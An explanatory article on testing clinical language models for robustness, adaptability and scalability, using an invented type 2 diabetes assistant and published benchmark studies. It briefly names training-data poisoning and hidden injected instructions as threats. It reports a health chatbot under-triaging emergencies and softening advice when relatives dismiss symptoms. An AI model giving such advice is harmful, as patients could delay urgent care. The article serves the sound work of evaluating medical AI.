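# Evaluating clinical language models for robustness, adaptability and scalability in personalised care

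## What do robustness, adaptability and scalability mean for a clinical language model?

A clinical language model is a large language model, general or specialised, that clinicians or patients use for a medical task. It learns to continue a passage by training on very large collections of text, and further training teaches it to answer questions and follow instructions. People use these models to explain conditions in plain language, summarise records, extract medication lists from discharge notes, and suggest diagnoses or treatments. In *Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy*, Ye, Dineen and colleagues (2025) sort these uses into four levels by how much the model may do, and each level inherits the unsolved problems of those below it. At the lowest level, the model only gives information, such as what an MRI is. At the second, it extracts and summarises clinical data. At the third,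 it makes recommendations, such as whether an MRI is appropriate for a particular patient. At the highest, it prepares actions, such as a draft order, for a clinician to sign.

A personalised application is one where the answer should depend on facts about one patient, such as records, sensor data, circumstances or preferences. In Ye and colleagues' scheme, personalised advice begins at the level of recommendations. A very large number of clinicians already use models of this kind. OpenEvidence, a US company, answers clinicians' questions from the medical literature. It had 1.12 million verified US clinicians as users by September 2026 and was on track for more than 40 million queries in 30 days, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenEvidence, Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center partner to bring precision oncology AI*. The partnership with Memorial Sloan Kettering brings the company's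 answers into the hospital's record system, beside the patient's data.

The running example is an invented assistant that advises adults with type 2 diabetes. It reads a patient's diagnoses, laboratory results and current medicines, takes a question from the patient or a nurse, and proposes the next step in treatment for a clinician to confirm. All numbers about it are illustrative. Type 2 diabetes is a useful example because the right treatment varies so much from person to person. NICE, which writes treatment guidance for the National Health Service in England, gives separate advice on first medicines in *Type 2 diabetes in adults* (2015, last updated February 2026) for people with heart failure, narrowed arteries, early-onset diabetes, obesity, chronic kidney disease and frailty, and for people with none of these.

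### Examination scores no longer separate models

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed marking scheme, so anyone can compare models on the same cases. Some benchmarks mark summaries or conversations, and MedHELM covers a range of clinical tasks, but the best known is MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US Medical Licensing Examination. OpenEvidence's model Darwin achieved the first perfect MedQA score in September 2026, according to *OpenEvidence's new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark* (Bruce, 2026). TechTarget's *OpenEvidence launches 4 medical AI models* lists 660 correct answers out of 660 for Darwin, 99.7% for Claude Fable 5, 99.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash and 99.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On 660 questions, those percentages come to two, five and six mistakes.

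Such a benchmark is usually called "saturated", which *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine* explains as meaning that models have hit the ceiling and the test can hardly distinguish them. Earlier in 2026, MedQA still separated models. Oermann and colleagues compared general and specialised systems in *Nature Medicine*, and TechTarget reports that the systems' scores on 500 MedQA questions ranged from 97.4% for Gemini down to 88.4% for UpToDate's clinical tool. Even these differences are hard to interpret. According to JMIR, the study's peer reviewers objected that general models have trained on the answers to the questions in these databases. A model trained on the answers can get a question right without being able to work it out.

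A model that answers all 660 questions correctly could still have a true error rate as high as about 0.45% on questions of the same kind (the usual 95% limit is three divided by the number of questions). The bigger limitation is that clinical use differs from an examination. An examination question includes every relevant fact and has one agreed answer, whereas the diabetes assistant gets a record with last year's kidney test missing and a patient who writes "the white tablets make me ill".

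Harder tests still leave room for improvement. Darwin scored 72.8% on MedXpertQA, 82.7% on HealthBench Professional and 87.2% on NOHARM, according to Fierce Healthcare. But OpenEvidence itself cautioned that all these benchmarks test a model working alone, whereas clinicians use it as an aid to their own judgement. Ye and colleagues also point out that question-and-answer benchmarks rarely test consistency, fairness or whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy. A high score shows that a model knows a good deal of medicine, but not how it will perform when conditions change.

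### How the cases change

A distribution shift is a difference between the cases on which developers built or tested a model and the cases on which it is used. If X is the input (the facts about a patient) and Y is the outcome or the right answer, each clinic has a joint distribution P(X, Y), which is how often each combination of X and Y occurs there. This equals P(X) × P(Y|X), the frequency of each input times the probability of each outcome given that input. It also equals P(Y) × P(X|Y), the frequency of each outcome times the probability of each input given that outcome. *dashi* (2026), which presents a software library for measuring shifts, distinguishes three kinds, in each of which one factor changes while the other factor in the same product stays the same.

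In a covariate shift, the inputs change but the relationship between inputs and correct answers stays the same. In *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare*, Butler, Riley and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model trained on younger patients and then used for an older population. The diabetes assistant would undergo a covariate shift if it were moved from a hospital clinic to a general practice, where most patients are at an earlier stage of the disease.

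In a prior shift, also called label shift, the frequency of the outcomes changes but each outcome looks the same as before. For instance, disease rates differ between hospitals, but the symptoms of each disease do not. This can greatly change what share of a model's flags are right. Suppose the diabetes assistant flags patients who need an urgent kidney review. It catches 90% of the patients who need one and wrongly flags 10% of those who do not. In a specialist clinic where 20% of patients need the review, 69% of the flags are right. In a general practice where 2% need it, only 16% are right, even though the model's error rates are the same.

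Concept shift is a change in the link between a patient's details and the right answer, so that the right answer changes even though the patient has not. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) gives updated clinical guidelines as an example, and the guidance on type 2 diabetes changed in this way on 18 February 2026. Until then, most newly diagnosed people in England started on metformin. Since then, according to NICE's *Major changes to type 2 diabetes treatment could save thousands of lives*, most should get metformin together with an SGLT-2 inhibitor, a medicine that helps the kidneys remove excess sugar and also protects the heart and kidneys. An assistant that learned from 2025 records would give an outdated answer, and a benchmark with a 2025 answer key would mark the up-to-date answer wrong.

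Butler and colleagues argue that several parts of the distribution usually shift together in healthcare, and that the same statistical pattern can have different causes. In their hypothetical example, a sepsis model fails at a second hospital, where the inputs look different. Investigators reweight the data to compensate, but performance barely improves because the two hospitals use different monitors, which give different readings for the same patient. The solution is to calibrate the measurements. Butler and colleagues therefore also classify shifts by whether they come from who the patients are, how staff and instruments record them, or what the terms mean. The move from the Sepsis-2 to the Sepsis-3 criteria is an example of the last kind. It replaced markers of inflammation with markers of failing organs, which changed which patients count as septic.

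### Three properties and their formulas

Let S be a model's average score over a set of cases, from 0 to 100. Each answer may be scored against an answer key or, for free text, a rubric, which is a list of separate criteria, usually written by clinicians, that a grader uses to mark the answer.

Robustness is how well performance holds under a named change in conditions, with the model left as it is. Its simplest measure is the score lost between a source setting, where the model first proved itself, and a target setting:

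D = S(source) − S(target)

The target may be another hospital, a later year, or the same cases in other words. For the last of these, testers use a perturbation test, which changes one feature of a case and compares the model's answers before and after. The flip rate is then the share of cases in which the answer changes although the clinical facts have not. (A stricter relative, worst-at-k, averages the lowest score among k answers to the same case.)

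D is harder to interpret when the target consists of new patients, because their cases may be more difficult. If the diabetes assistant's score falls from 88 to 81 at a new clinic, and a panel of clinicians scores 5 points lower on the same new cases than on the original ones, most of the assistant's 7-point loss is probably due to the difficulty of the cases.

Adaptability is how much performance in a new setting improves for a given amount of local data, instruction or effort. With n local examples,

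A(n) = S(target, n) − S(target, 0)

Plotting the target score against n gives an adaptation curve, which shows how much the score improves with each further batch of examples. The n examples must not include any test cases, or the curve will measure memorisation. A small gain is also ambiguous because it could come from a model that starts at 95 in the new clinic and has little room to improve, or from one that stays near 60 despite the extra examples.

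Scalability is how well quality holds as the number and variety of patients and the volume of work grow, and at what cost. It takes three variables:

Q(v, g, c) = the score at volume v, for patient group g, at cost c per case

A health service that has fixed its volume, its budget and the longest wait it will accept can reduce this to one figure, the worst-group score, which is the lowest Q of any group under working conditions. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) recommends recording token usage (how much text a model processes) and latency (the delay before the answer). OpenEvidence's models illustrate the trade-off between speed and detail. According to TechTarget, the default model answers in under five seconds, a second takes about 30 seconds, and a third takes five minutes to produce a full report. Darwin, the model with the perfect MedQA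 score, is open only to institutional partners and researchers. At 40 million queries a month, an error rate of one in a thousand would mean 40,000 wrong answers a month.

A model can do well on one of the three properties and poorly on another. The table gives illustrative scores for three versions of the diabetes assistant. The last column is the score at the home clinic when the assistant must handle the full patient volume on a fixed budget.

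| Version | Home clinic | New clinic, unchanged | New clinic, after 200 local examples | Home clinic, full volume and fixed budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large general model | 90 | 87 | 88 | 78 |
| Model specialised on home-clinic records | 92 | 78 | 90 | 91 |
| Simple model with stock answers | 75 | 75 | 76 | 75 |

The large general model is robust, losing 3 points at the new clinic, but it gains only 1 point from local data and loses 12 when the budget limits how much text it can process per patient. The specialised model loses 14 points at the new clinic, regains 12 of them with local examples, and handles high volume well. The simple model loses no points anywhere but is still the worst choice in every column, so a loss means little without the starting score.

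*Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis* (2026) compares medically specialised models with general ones on reworded cases and finds that specialisation gives no consistent advantage. Some specialised models are among the most stable, but strong general models are comparably stable. A hospital that pays for a medically specialised model should therefore not assume that it is stable.

### Stability and responsiveness pull against each other

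All this assumes that one knows when an answer should stay the same, which is the hard part in personalised care. A good model ignores irrelevant changes and responds to relevant ones, but the same edit can be irrelevant for one patient and relevant for another. Lowering a patient's age at diagnosis from 58 to 55, with nothing else different, should not change the advice, but lowering it from 41 to 38 should, because NICE now recommends a further type of medicine, a GLP-1 receptor agonist or tirzepatide, for people diagnosed before the age of 40.

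Let f be the model, x a case and t a change to that case. If t doesn't change the right answer, f(t(x)) should equal f(x). If t does change it, f(t(x)) should be the new right answer. A flip rate tests only the first condition. An assistant that recommends metformin with an SGLT-2 inhibitor to everybody would be dangerous, yet its flip rate would be zero. Paired tests of personalisation can expose this failure because they use a second set of pairs, in which one relevant fact differs.

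Patient records cannot settle which changes to the input should affect a model's answer. NICE examined the anonymised records of almost 590,000 people and found that doctors often under-prescribe SGLT-2 inhibitors to women, older people and Black people. In such data, a patient's sex or ethnicity predicts the prescription, so a model that reproduced the pattern would match the records but contradict the guideline. Somebody with clinical knowledge has to decide, before the test, which changes should alter the answer and in which direction. If this is decided afterwards, almost any result can pass for a success, because an unchanged answer can be called "robust" and a changed one "personalised".

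### The robustness specification

*Robustness tests for biomedical foundation models should tailor to specifications* (Xian, Baker and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest proposal for making that decision in advance. A foundation model is a large model that others can put to many uses, and the biomedical ones include language models and models that read medical images. Xian and colleagues looked at how the developers of over 50 of them had tested robustness. They found no robustness test for 31.4%. The most common evidence, in 33.3%, was a consistent score across several datasets. Only 9.8% used data from external sites, 5.9% used deliberately shifted data and 3.9% used synthetic data. The sample is small (the percentages fit 51 models, which would make the external-site group five models), but consistent scores across datasets were clearly more common than any of these other three kinds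 of evidence.

Consistent scores across datasets are weak evidence because, as Xian and colleagues note, the relationship between the datasets is generally unknown. Two sets of examination questions may look like different settings but differ little in ways that matter to a patient. External validation tests a model on data from an institution that played no part in building it, which at least guarantees that the data come from a different hospital.

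"Robustness" covers many things. *A scoping review of robustness concepts for machine learning in healthcare* (Balendran, Beji and colleagues, 2025) identified eight concepts in 274 publications, ranging from noisy inputs and missing data to deliberate attacks, and found that researchers' choice among them depended heavily on the type of data and model. Xian and colleagues divide robustness more finely, into theoretical, engineering and application types. The theoretical types separate natural variation from malicious manipulation, average performance from worst-case performance, and resistance to unfamiliar inputs from resistance to precisely defined interventions. Another theoretical type covers the effect of adding or removing data and features during development. The engineering types differ by where the damage occurs: during development, as when someone poisons the training data; during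 use, as when hidden instructions enter the input; or in one component of a larger system. The application types are closest to clinical practice, and the last column applies them to the diabetes assistant.

| Type | What should hold | For the diabetes assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Group | Performance across subpopulations | Advice as sound for frail women of 80 as for men of 50 |
| Instance | The answer to one case under changes that preserve the right answer | Same advice when a letter misspells "metformin" |
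| Longitudinal | Performance over time | Same quality two years after launch |
| Knowledge | Medical knowledge when names or relations vary | A brand name in place of "dapagliflozin" |
| Vendor | Results across makers of instruments | Glucose sensors from two manufacturers |
| Uncertainty-aware | Proper allowance for doubt | Two conflicting blood results lead to a request for a repeat |
| Prevalence-shift | Performance when disease becomes more or less common | A clinic with twice the usual rate of kidney disease |
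| Behavioural | Conduct over continued interaction | The tenth reply as careful as the first |

No project can test everything here, and Xian and colleagues find that the two established technical approaches are poor guides to what to leave out. Adversarial testing searches for harmful inputs within a set distance of the original, such as a maximum number of altered characters, but those inputs may never occur in a clinic. Interventional testing needs a causal graph, a map of which variables influence which, and many tasks don't have one. It also aims for invariance, meaning that the model's behaviour should stay the same after an intervention, and one of their examples is a shift in the patient's age. But the diabetes assistant should behave differently when a patient's age crosses the boundary of 40.

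Their alternative borrows from software engineering, where testers with limited time run the most important cases first. For each task, the developers write a robustness specification, which lists in advance the changes under which the application must keep its performance. Each entry pairs a mechanism that could degrade the model with the performance measure to protect. Testers then turn each entry into a few quantitative tests, often by editing an existing case report. The measure may be an average, a comparison between groups or a worst case, and Xian and colleagues recommend the worst case where the stakes are high.

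They illustrate the idea with a hypothetical pharmacy chatbot that can generate requests for over-the-counter medicines. Its specification has nine entries, which fall into three groups, although the list does not label them. Some require the answer to stay the same, so the chatbot has to withstand paraphrases and typing errors, cope with specialised vocabulary and manufacturers' product names, and stay reliable through 12 turns of conversation. Others require it to adapt its recommendations to drug combinations, dosage limits, adverse interactions and the patient's history. Stock levels and the provider's preferences may also affect what it recommends. The rest concern the limits of its role. It will refuse to supply prescription drugs, may refuse a patient who withholds necessary information, and has to deal with off-topic requests and drugs that do not exist.

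The example is a persuasive checklist but lacks the detail of a test plan. It sets no limit on how much performance may fall under any entry, and readers must infer whether a given change should alter the model's answer. Xian and colleagues propose it without trial data showing that models tested this way do better in use. It appeals in practice partly because the alternatives are vague. The EU's AI Act, as Xian and colleagues quote it, requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies", which gives a tester no way to decide whether a system passes.

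A specification can also require test cases to be realistic. Chang, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, reviewed 33 studies of medical language models and judged that only 11 used scenarios a clinician could plausibly meet. Of the 19 they classed as implausible, 15 depended on an intent to deceive, such as asking the model to explain why a wrong answer is correct. Under their rules, which anyone drafting test cases can use, missing information is realistic if the record reads "not documented", but not if a masking symbol replaces the missing word. A false statement is realistic if it could come from a patient's faulty memory or a hurried handover. Chang and colleagues add that attacks are still worth testing, but that such tests measure something different from tests of routine use.

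A short specification for the diabetes assistant might look like this. The clinical content follows NICE's February 2026 guidance, and the limits are illustrative.

| Change | Required behaviour | Measure and limit |
|---|---|---|
| Patient rewords or misspells the question | Same recommendation | Flip rate at most 2% |
| A result appears in a scanned letter instead of the results table | Same recommendation | Flip rate at most 2% |
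| Kidney function reads "not documented" | Ask for the test before proposing a new medicine | At least 98% of cases |
| Age at diagnosis moves from 41 to 38 | Consider a GLP-1 receptor agonist or tirzepatide | At least 95% of pairs |
| Record gains heart failure, kidney disease or frailty | Follow the guideline's section for that condition | At least 95% of pairs |
| NICE revises its guidance | No superseded advice after the update | Zero cases in a fixed test set |
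| Clinic with older patients and more kidney disease | Quality holds | Loss of at most 3 points |
| Any patient group with at least 200 test cases | Quality holds | Worst-group score within 5 points of the average |
| Question about type 1 diabetes or an emergency | Hand over to a clinician | At least 99% of cases |

An assistant that never changes its answer would fail half of the entries, even though it would score well on flip rate alone. The entry on revised guidance also concerns adaptability, because somebody has to update the assistant, and every update is a reason to rerun the whole list. Xian and colleagues see a use for robustness tests at each kind of update, from resource-intensive changes to the model's weights, which only the provider can make, to a new prompt, which a user can write with little effort.

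### Changes that nobody put on the list

Xian and colleagues write that, for efficiency, it is sufficient to protect performance against "commonly anticipated degradation mechanisms", but the damage may come from a mechanism nobody anticipated. Butler and colleagues note that COVID-19 had no diagnosis code of its own until April 2020, and that hospitals recorded early cases as pneumonia or acute respiratory distress. No specification from 2019 would have included that change. They add that some shifts have unknown or undocumented origins, and that it may be unclear beforehand which variations a given model is sensitive to. Developers can also train a model to pass the entries on a published list, which makes its score less informative about how it handles anything else.

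Balendran and colleagues compare medical software with medicines. Trials before approval cannot reveal every adverse effect of a drug. The thalidomide disaster, which harmed newborns whom no trial had observed, led to pharmacovigilance, the continuing surveillance of drugs on the market. Balendran and colleagues report discussions of an equivalent for medical software, called "algorithmovigilance". Trials were still considered worthwhile after thalidomide, and by the same reasoning a specification can be useful as one part of a larger scheme even if the objection shows that it is not sufficient on its own. Xian and colleagues take a similar view elsewhere in the article, where they propose linking specifications to incident reports and revising the entries as new risks emerge.

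A specification can also help catch unforeseen problems before launch, because an entry can name a setting without naming a possible cause of failure. If the diabetes assistant has to maintain its score on 500 consecutive patients from a clinic that had no part in its development, the test will cover that clinic's peculiarities, including ones nobody has thought of. The result will reveal a failure but, as the case of the sepsis model and the monitors shows, will not explain it. Only about five of the models in the survey by Xian and colleagues had been tested on data from outside sites. To deal with changes after launch, the assistant's owners need a monthly check on new cases and somebody with the authority to switch it off.

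## Does the model give the same answer when the same case is worded differently?

A patient might tell the diabetes assistant "my sugars are all over the place", while a nurse might describe the same patient as having "poor glycaemic control". If the record behind both messages is the same, the recommendation should be the same. A perturbation test of wording can check this, but the answers may also differ because the new wording means something slightly different, or because the model gives different answers to identical wording.

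### How the test works

Testers begin with a case that has a clear right answer, because two different answers to a borderline case may both be acceptable. For the diabetes assistant, the case could be a newly diagnosed 58-year-old man with healthy kidneys and no heart disease who asks what he should take. Under NICE's current guidance, the answer should be metformin with an SGLT-2 inhibitor.

*Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis* used the language model GPT-4o-mini to rewrite each of 200 multiple-choice questions in ten ways. Some rewrites spelled out or introduced abbreviations, or swapped medical terms for everyday ones. Others reordered the sentences, reframed the question or copied the style of a clinical note. The researchers told the model not to change any numbers, negations, timing, severity, drugs or doses.

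The researchers then checked that each rewording kept the meaning, using three models trained to judge whether one text implies another. They kept a rewording only if at least two of the three models judged that it and the original implied each other. They checked both directions because "diabetes with kidney disease" implies "diabetes", so a one-way check could pass a rewording that dropped the kidney disease. Measuring text similarity, a common shortcut, can miss changes in meaning because "patient has chest pain" and "patient denies chest pain" can score as very similar. Of the 2,000 rewordings, 1,776 passed, and 1,761 remained after review by two language models and a clinician.

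About 12% of the rewordings were discarded, even though GPT-4o-mini had strict instructions to preserve the meaning. Some of these probably did preserve it, because the clinician reviewed only rewordings that had passed the automated check. But testers who skip the check risk counting a correct response to a changed case as a failure.

Finally, testers run both versions several times. Language models usually generate text with some randomness, controlled by a setting called temperature, and answers can vary even at a temperature of zero. *Patient Register Does Not Alter Clinical AI Diagnosis* (Xia, 2026) ran every version of every case three times at temperature zero. GPT-6.2 Astra gave the same leading diagnosis all three times in 95.1% of cases, compared with 17.8% for MedGemma 1.5 4B, a small medical model.

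If testers run each version only once, the flip rate mixes the effect of the wording with this ordinary variation. They can separate the two by subtraction:

wording effect = B − W

B is how often an answer to the original version differs from an answer to the reworded one, and W is how often two answers to the same version differ. Suppose testers run 200 cases through the diabetes assistant, five times in each wording, and find that B is 5% and W is 3%. The rewording accounts for only 2 of the 5 percentage points. This assistant could not meet the specification's limit of a 2% flip rate even if rewording had no effect, because its answers to the same version already differ 3% of the time.

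The number of cases also limits what a test can show. By the rule of three from the previous section, if none of 50 cases flips, the true flip rate could still be as high as 6%. Lowering that limit to 2% takes 150 cases without a flip. For the same reason, failing to find a significant difference does not prove that wording has no effect. Xia therefore used an equivalence test, which fixes in advance the largest difference that would count as negligible. The effect of wording counts as negligible only if the whole 95% confidence interval for the difference lies within that margin.

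With free-text answers, testers must also decide when two answers count as the same. In Xia's study, the models often repeated the patient's own words instead of the medical terms on a keyword list, so the keyword check counted information as missing when it was only worded differently. The check reported a loss of 6.85 percentage points of clinical information when patients used unusual language. Xia prefers a measure called "semantic similarity", but it also depends on wording. It divides the number of words or characters two answers share by the number that appear in either, so changing "start metformin" to "stop metformin" in a long answer would barely affect it. Diagnostic accuracy and case-by-case review are more informative.

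### Small models change their answers more often

*Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis* used its checked rewordings to test 16 small open models, which anyone can download and run. The models had 1.5 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). On average, a rewording changed the answer 7% to 17% of the time, depending on the model and the set of questions. The researchers read each answer directly from the probabilities the model gave to the options, which removes run-to-run variation, so the changes came from the wording. Reframing the question and replacing clinical terms with lay ones were among the most disruptive edits. Abbreviations and switches between active and passive sentences generally had less effect. The sensitivity to lay terms is a concern for tools that patients use, since patients mostly write in those terms.

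An average flip rate of 7% to 17% understates how many cases are fragile. For 15% to 37% of the questions, at least one of the roughly nine rewordings changed whether the answer was right. Compressing a model to save memory, as a hospital might do to run it on its own computers, often increased the share of fragile cases. For LLaMA 3.1 8B on one set of questions, that share rose from 12% at full precision to 20% after compression.

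The largest models answer much more consistently, at least when they receive the whole case at once. Xia took 400 real outpatient and emergency cases from a hospital in Shanghai and rewrote each in six styles: neutral, very polite, less educated, anxious, dialectal and medically well informed. Before the rewriting, annotators listed the onset, trigger, symptoms and important negative findings of each case, and any rewrite that departed from the list was redone. Eight models each received every version three times in both Chinese and English, for a total of 115,200 calls. The table gives the Chinese results for the five strongest models.

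| Model | Diagnostic accuracy, lowest to highest of six styles | Same leading diagnosis in all three runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.9–99.1% | 95.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.5–98.2% | 93.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 96.7–97.8% | 92.0% |
| Qwen4-Max | 93.0–95.8% | 83.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 91.3–94.0% | 79.8% |

Accuracy differed by less than 3 points between writing styles. Changes in individual answers could cancel out and leave accuracy similar, but a review of all 400 cases for Gemini 4 Carbon found that the leading diagnosis changed in only 22 (5.5%), and only in detail. When the model was given identical wording three times, its leading diagnosis varied in 8% of cases, so writing style added little or nothing to the ordinary variation.

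However, Xia's test setup was favourable. The study included only complete records of common conditions with a definite diagnosis, and it told the models which hospital department the patient had attended, which is a strong hint. Some confidence intervals for the accuracy of Qwen4-Max and GPT-6.2 Sol also extended beyond the 3-point margin, so the evidence for strict equivalence is weaker for those models.

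The result may not carry over to conversations either. Xia cites 2026 work by Omar and colleagues, who found that a patient's way of talking did change an AI agent's advice. Xia's explanation is that the patient's manner affects what the agent asks next, and therefore which facts it learns. An anxious patient who keeps returning to the fear of a heart attack may never mention a new medicine. If Xia is right, a hospital that tests the diabetes assistant on complete written cases will learn little about how it handles a conversation.

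Rewording can also change models' answers to factual questions about local policy. *AusClinBench* (2026) compares models' answers with current Australian clinical rules. In July 2026, ten models gave consistent answers to between 67% and 93% of paraphrased items. Two identical runs of one model agreed on 97.2% of answers, which suggests that variation between runs was not the main cause of the inconsistency. But there were only 15 items, so the lowest and highest results were 10 and 14 consistent items, and their 95% intervals overlap (roughly 42–85% and 70–99%). These results give reason to suspect that some models are sensitive to paraphrase, but the sample is too small to rank them.

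### Misspellings, missing words and changes to the prompt

Patients also make typing errors. *Performance of Large Language Models Under Input Variability in Health Care Applications* (Joshi, 2026) cites an estimate that about 14% of health searches contain one. Joshi tested GPT, Llama and the older BlueBERT on three tasks: detecting the emotion in a tweet, sorting medical abstracts by condition and answering questions about a medical note. Joshi altered the texts by introducing misspellings, replacing words with others that sound alike ("decease" for "disease") or removing words. Each alteration was tested at three levels, up to 30% for the sound-alikes and 50% for the other two.

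Of the 270 resulting scores, 151 (56%) either improved or fell by less than 5%, and 15 fell by more than half. Joshi reads this as notable robustness. That seems generous, because the other 44% fell by 5% or more, which few clinics would accept. On the other hand, the most heavily altered text has far more errors than a tired patient would type. Removing words lowered scores the most, but this is partly expected, since a removed word can take a clinical fact with it. If the name of the drug is missing, for example, a model's failure to answer doesn't show that it is sensitive to wording.

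The instructions given with a case can vary as well as the case itself. Harada (2026), in *Prompt-Induced Output Variability and Structured-Output Integrity in Local Open Large Language Models*, tested three open models that run on a single workstation. Each of six invented emergency cases unfolded in three stages, and at each stage the model had to give probabilities for ten diagnoses and eight actions, such as giving antibiotics or moving the patient to intensive care. Harada compared a neutral prompt with 20 variants that changed things like politeness, urgency, length or attitude to risk.

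The study measured changes in the models' probabilities with the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they diverge. In every combination of model and general instructions, the probabilities of actions changed more than those of diagnoses. By the last stage, the top action differed from the one under the neutral prompt in 25% to 58% of comparisons. Instructions that asked for stable, evidence-based reports reduced the average distance by 27% for Gemma 3 12B but barely reduced it for the other two models.

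Harada warns that the benchmark measures stability, not correctness. Each comparison is also between one run and another at a temperature above zero, so some of the differences must be ordinary variation. The finding about actions is still relevant to the diabetes assistant, whose whole job is to propose the next step. A study of diagnoses, such as Xia's, may overstate how consistent a model would be when choosing treatments.

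Tools that detect a model's errors can also be sensitive to wording. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) trained simple classifiers on textbook language to tell from a model's internal activity whether a medical statement was correct. They then tested the classifiers on the same facts written in the style of patients, clinical notes and casual online posts. The chance that a classifier ranked a true statement above a false one fell by about 10 percentage points on average. A tool checked only on textbook prose would therefore probably miss more errors in real clinical notes.

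### The worst of many answers

A flip rate shows whether answers change, but not how bad they get. Worst-at-k fills this gap, because only the lowest of each case's k scores counts. Over N cases, it is:

worst-at-k = (1/N) × Σ min(sᵢ₁, …, sᵢₖ)

where sᵢⱼ is the score of the jth answer to case i.

The best-known use of repeated questioning is in HealthBench, OpenAI's 2025 set of 5,000 health conversations, where an automated grader marks models' answers against doctors' rubrics. OpenAI had each model answer the same question 16 times, and the worst score could be a third lower than the average, according to TechRound. OpenAI's o3 averaged 60 out of 100, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, so a fall of a third would take it to 40. A low-scoring answer is not necessarily dangerous, since answers can also lose marks for being incomplete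 or unclear. But *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) notes that models remained unreliable in emergencies and at asking for missing context.

Scores fall so far because the chance of at least one unsafe answer grows with each answer to a case. Suppose the diabetes assistant gives a safe answer 95% of the time and its failures occur at random. The probability that every answer to a case is safe is then about 81% with four answers, 66% with eight and 44% (0.95¹⁶) with 16. For all 16 to be safe in 95% of cases, each answer would have to be safe about 99.7% of the time.

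But failures are usually concentrated in certain cases. A second assistant might always be safe on 95% of cases and always unsafe on the other 5%. Its average would be the same, but all 16 answers would be safe in 95% of cases. For this average, 44% is the lowest possible result, and the figure rises as failures are concentrated in fewer cases. The second assistant would also be easier to repair, because running each case once would expose all of its failures.

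*Humanity's First Exam* (2026) tests how consistently current models answer general questions when the wording changes. It has 136 families of questions, each in four wordings, and a model passes a family only if it answers all four correctly on four separate runs, which takes 16 correct answers. The top five models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. A model with 98% accuracy would pass 72% of families if its failures were random. The most reliable model passed about 92%, so its failures must have been concentrated in a small number of families. The least reliable passed about 20%, although it could answer nearly every family correctly at least some of the time. The questions are not medical, but the method would transfer easily to clinical cases.

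Worst-at-16 does not measure the risk to a patient who asks once, which is still 5% in the example. It is more relevant when many patients bring similar cases, or when one person with a chronic disease asks similar questions throughout the year. It also depends on k, so only figures with the same k are comparable. Marking errors can distort it because the lowest of 16 marks is the one most likely to be too low.

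HealthBench's published worst-case results come from models from early 2025, but more recent data could produce new ones. *InclusionMed* (2026) ran 22 models, including Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5, eight times each on all 525 cases of HealthBench Professional. It reports each model's average over its 4,200 scores, which would be the same for a model that always scores 60 as for one that scores 30 in half its runs and 90 in the other half. Calculating worst-at-8 from those scores would require no new runs and would be more informative about safety.

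### When a relative says it is nothing

Some changes in wording leave the clinical facts the same but could push the model toward a different answer. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* examined this in the consumer health tool that OpenAI launched in January 2026. Triage is the decision about how urgently a patient needs care. Clinicians wrote 60 short cases in 21 areas of medicine, and researchers presented each one under 16 conditions, which gave 960 responses. The conditions combined several factors, such as a relative's comments and barriers to getting care, in a factorial design, which lets researchers estimate the effect of each factor by averaging over the others.

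In some versions, family or friends played down the symptoms. In edge cases this shifted the advice, mostly towards less urgent care, with an odds ratio of 11.7. To give a sense of scale, an odds ratio of that size would raise a 5% chance of a shift to 38%. The 95% interval runs from 3.7 to 36.6, which would mean anything from 16% to 66%, so the effect is clearly present but its size is very uncertain. (The study found no significant effect of race or gender, though it could not rule out a meaningful one.)

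The test also exposed errors unrelated to rewording. ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52% of the emergencies. It recognised strokes and severe allergic reactions, but it advised some patients with diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, to seek care within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to an emergency department. Messages about crisis support appeared less often when patients with suicidal thoughts described a specific method than when they did not. A flip rate would not detect this error, because the facts changed and the response moved in the wrong direction.

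Sixty cases under 16 conditions make 960 combinations, so the total allows for one response to each. That is enough to estimate average effects, but not to tell whether a particular case would get different advice if the same prompt were run again. Repeating even a tenth of the combinations five times would have given an estimate of how much responses to the same prompt vary.

### Stable answers can be wrong

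Stability alone is a poor reason to choose a model, because a model can consistently give the same wrong answer. *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Language Models* (2026) tested Gemma 2 on 200 MedQA questions in five prompt styles. On 77 of them (38.5%), the model chose the same wrong option every time. In *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis*, the smallest version of Qwen 2.5 had the most stable result on MedQA. Rewording changed whether its answer was right on only 15% of questions, but its accuracy was 29%, compared with the 20% expected from guessing among five options.

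*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) reports that models which apply medical concepts more consistently are also more prone to a set of known medical mistakes, even after accounting for their MedQA scores. The statistical evidence for this association is only moderately strong (p = 0.036). The association holds between models, not within any one model, so it doesn't show that making a model more consistent would make it worse. But a hospital that uses consistency to choose between two models with equal examination scores should check which mistakes each one makes consistently.

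A reverse test can reveal whether a correct answer rests on the facts of the case. Testers remove information needed for the answer and see whether the model answers anyway. In a multiple-choice test the model must pick an option, so testers look at its accuracy instead. With five options, accuracy should fall to about 20% once the question can no longer be answered. If it stays well above that, the model may have memorised the question or learned which options tend to be right. *Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models* cites evidence that language models can beat chance even when testers delete the whole question and leave only the options.

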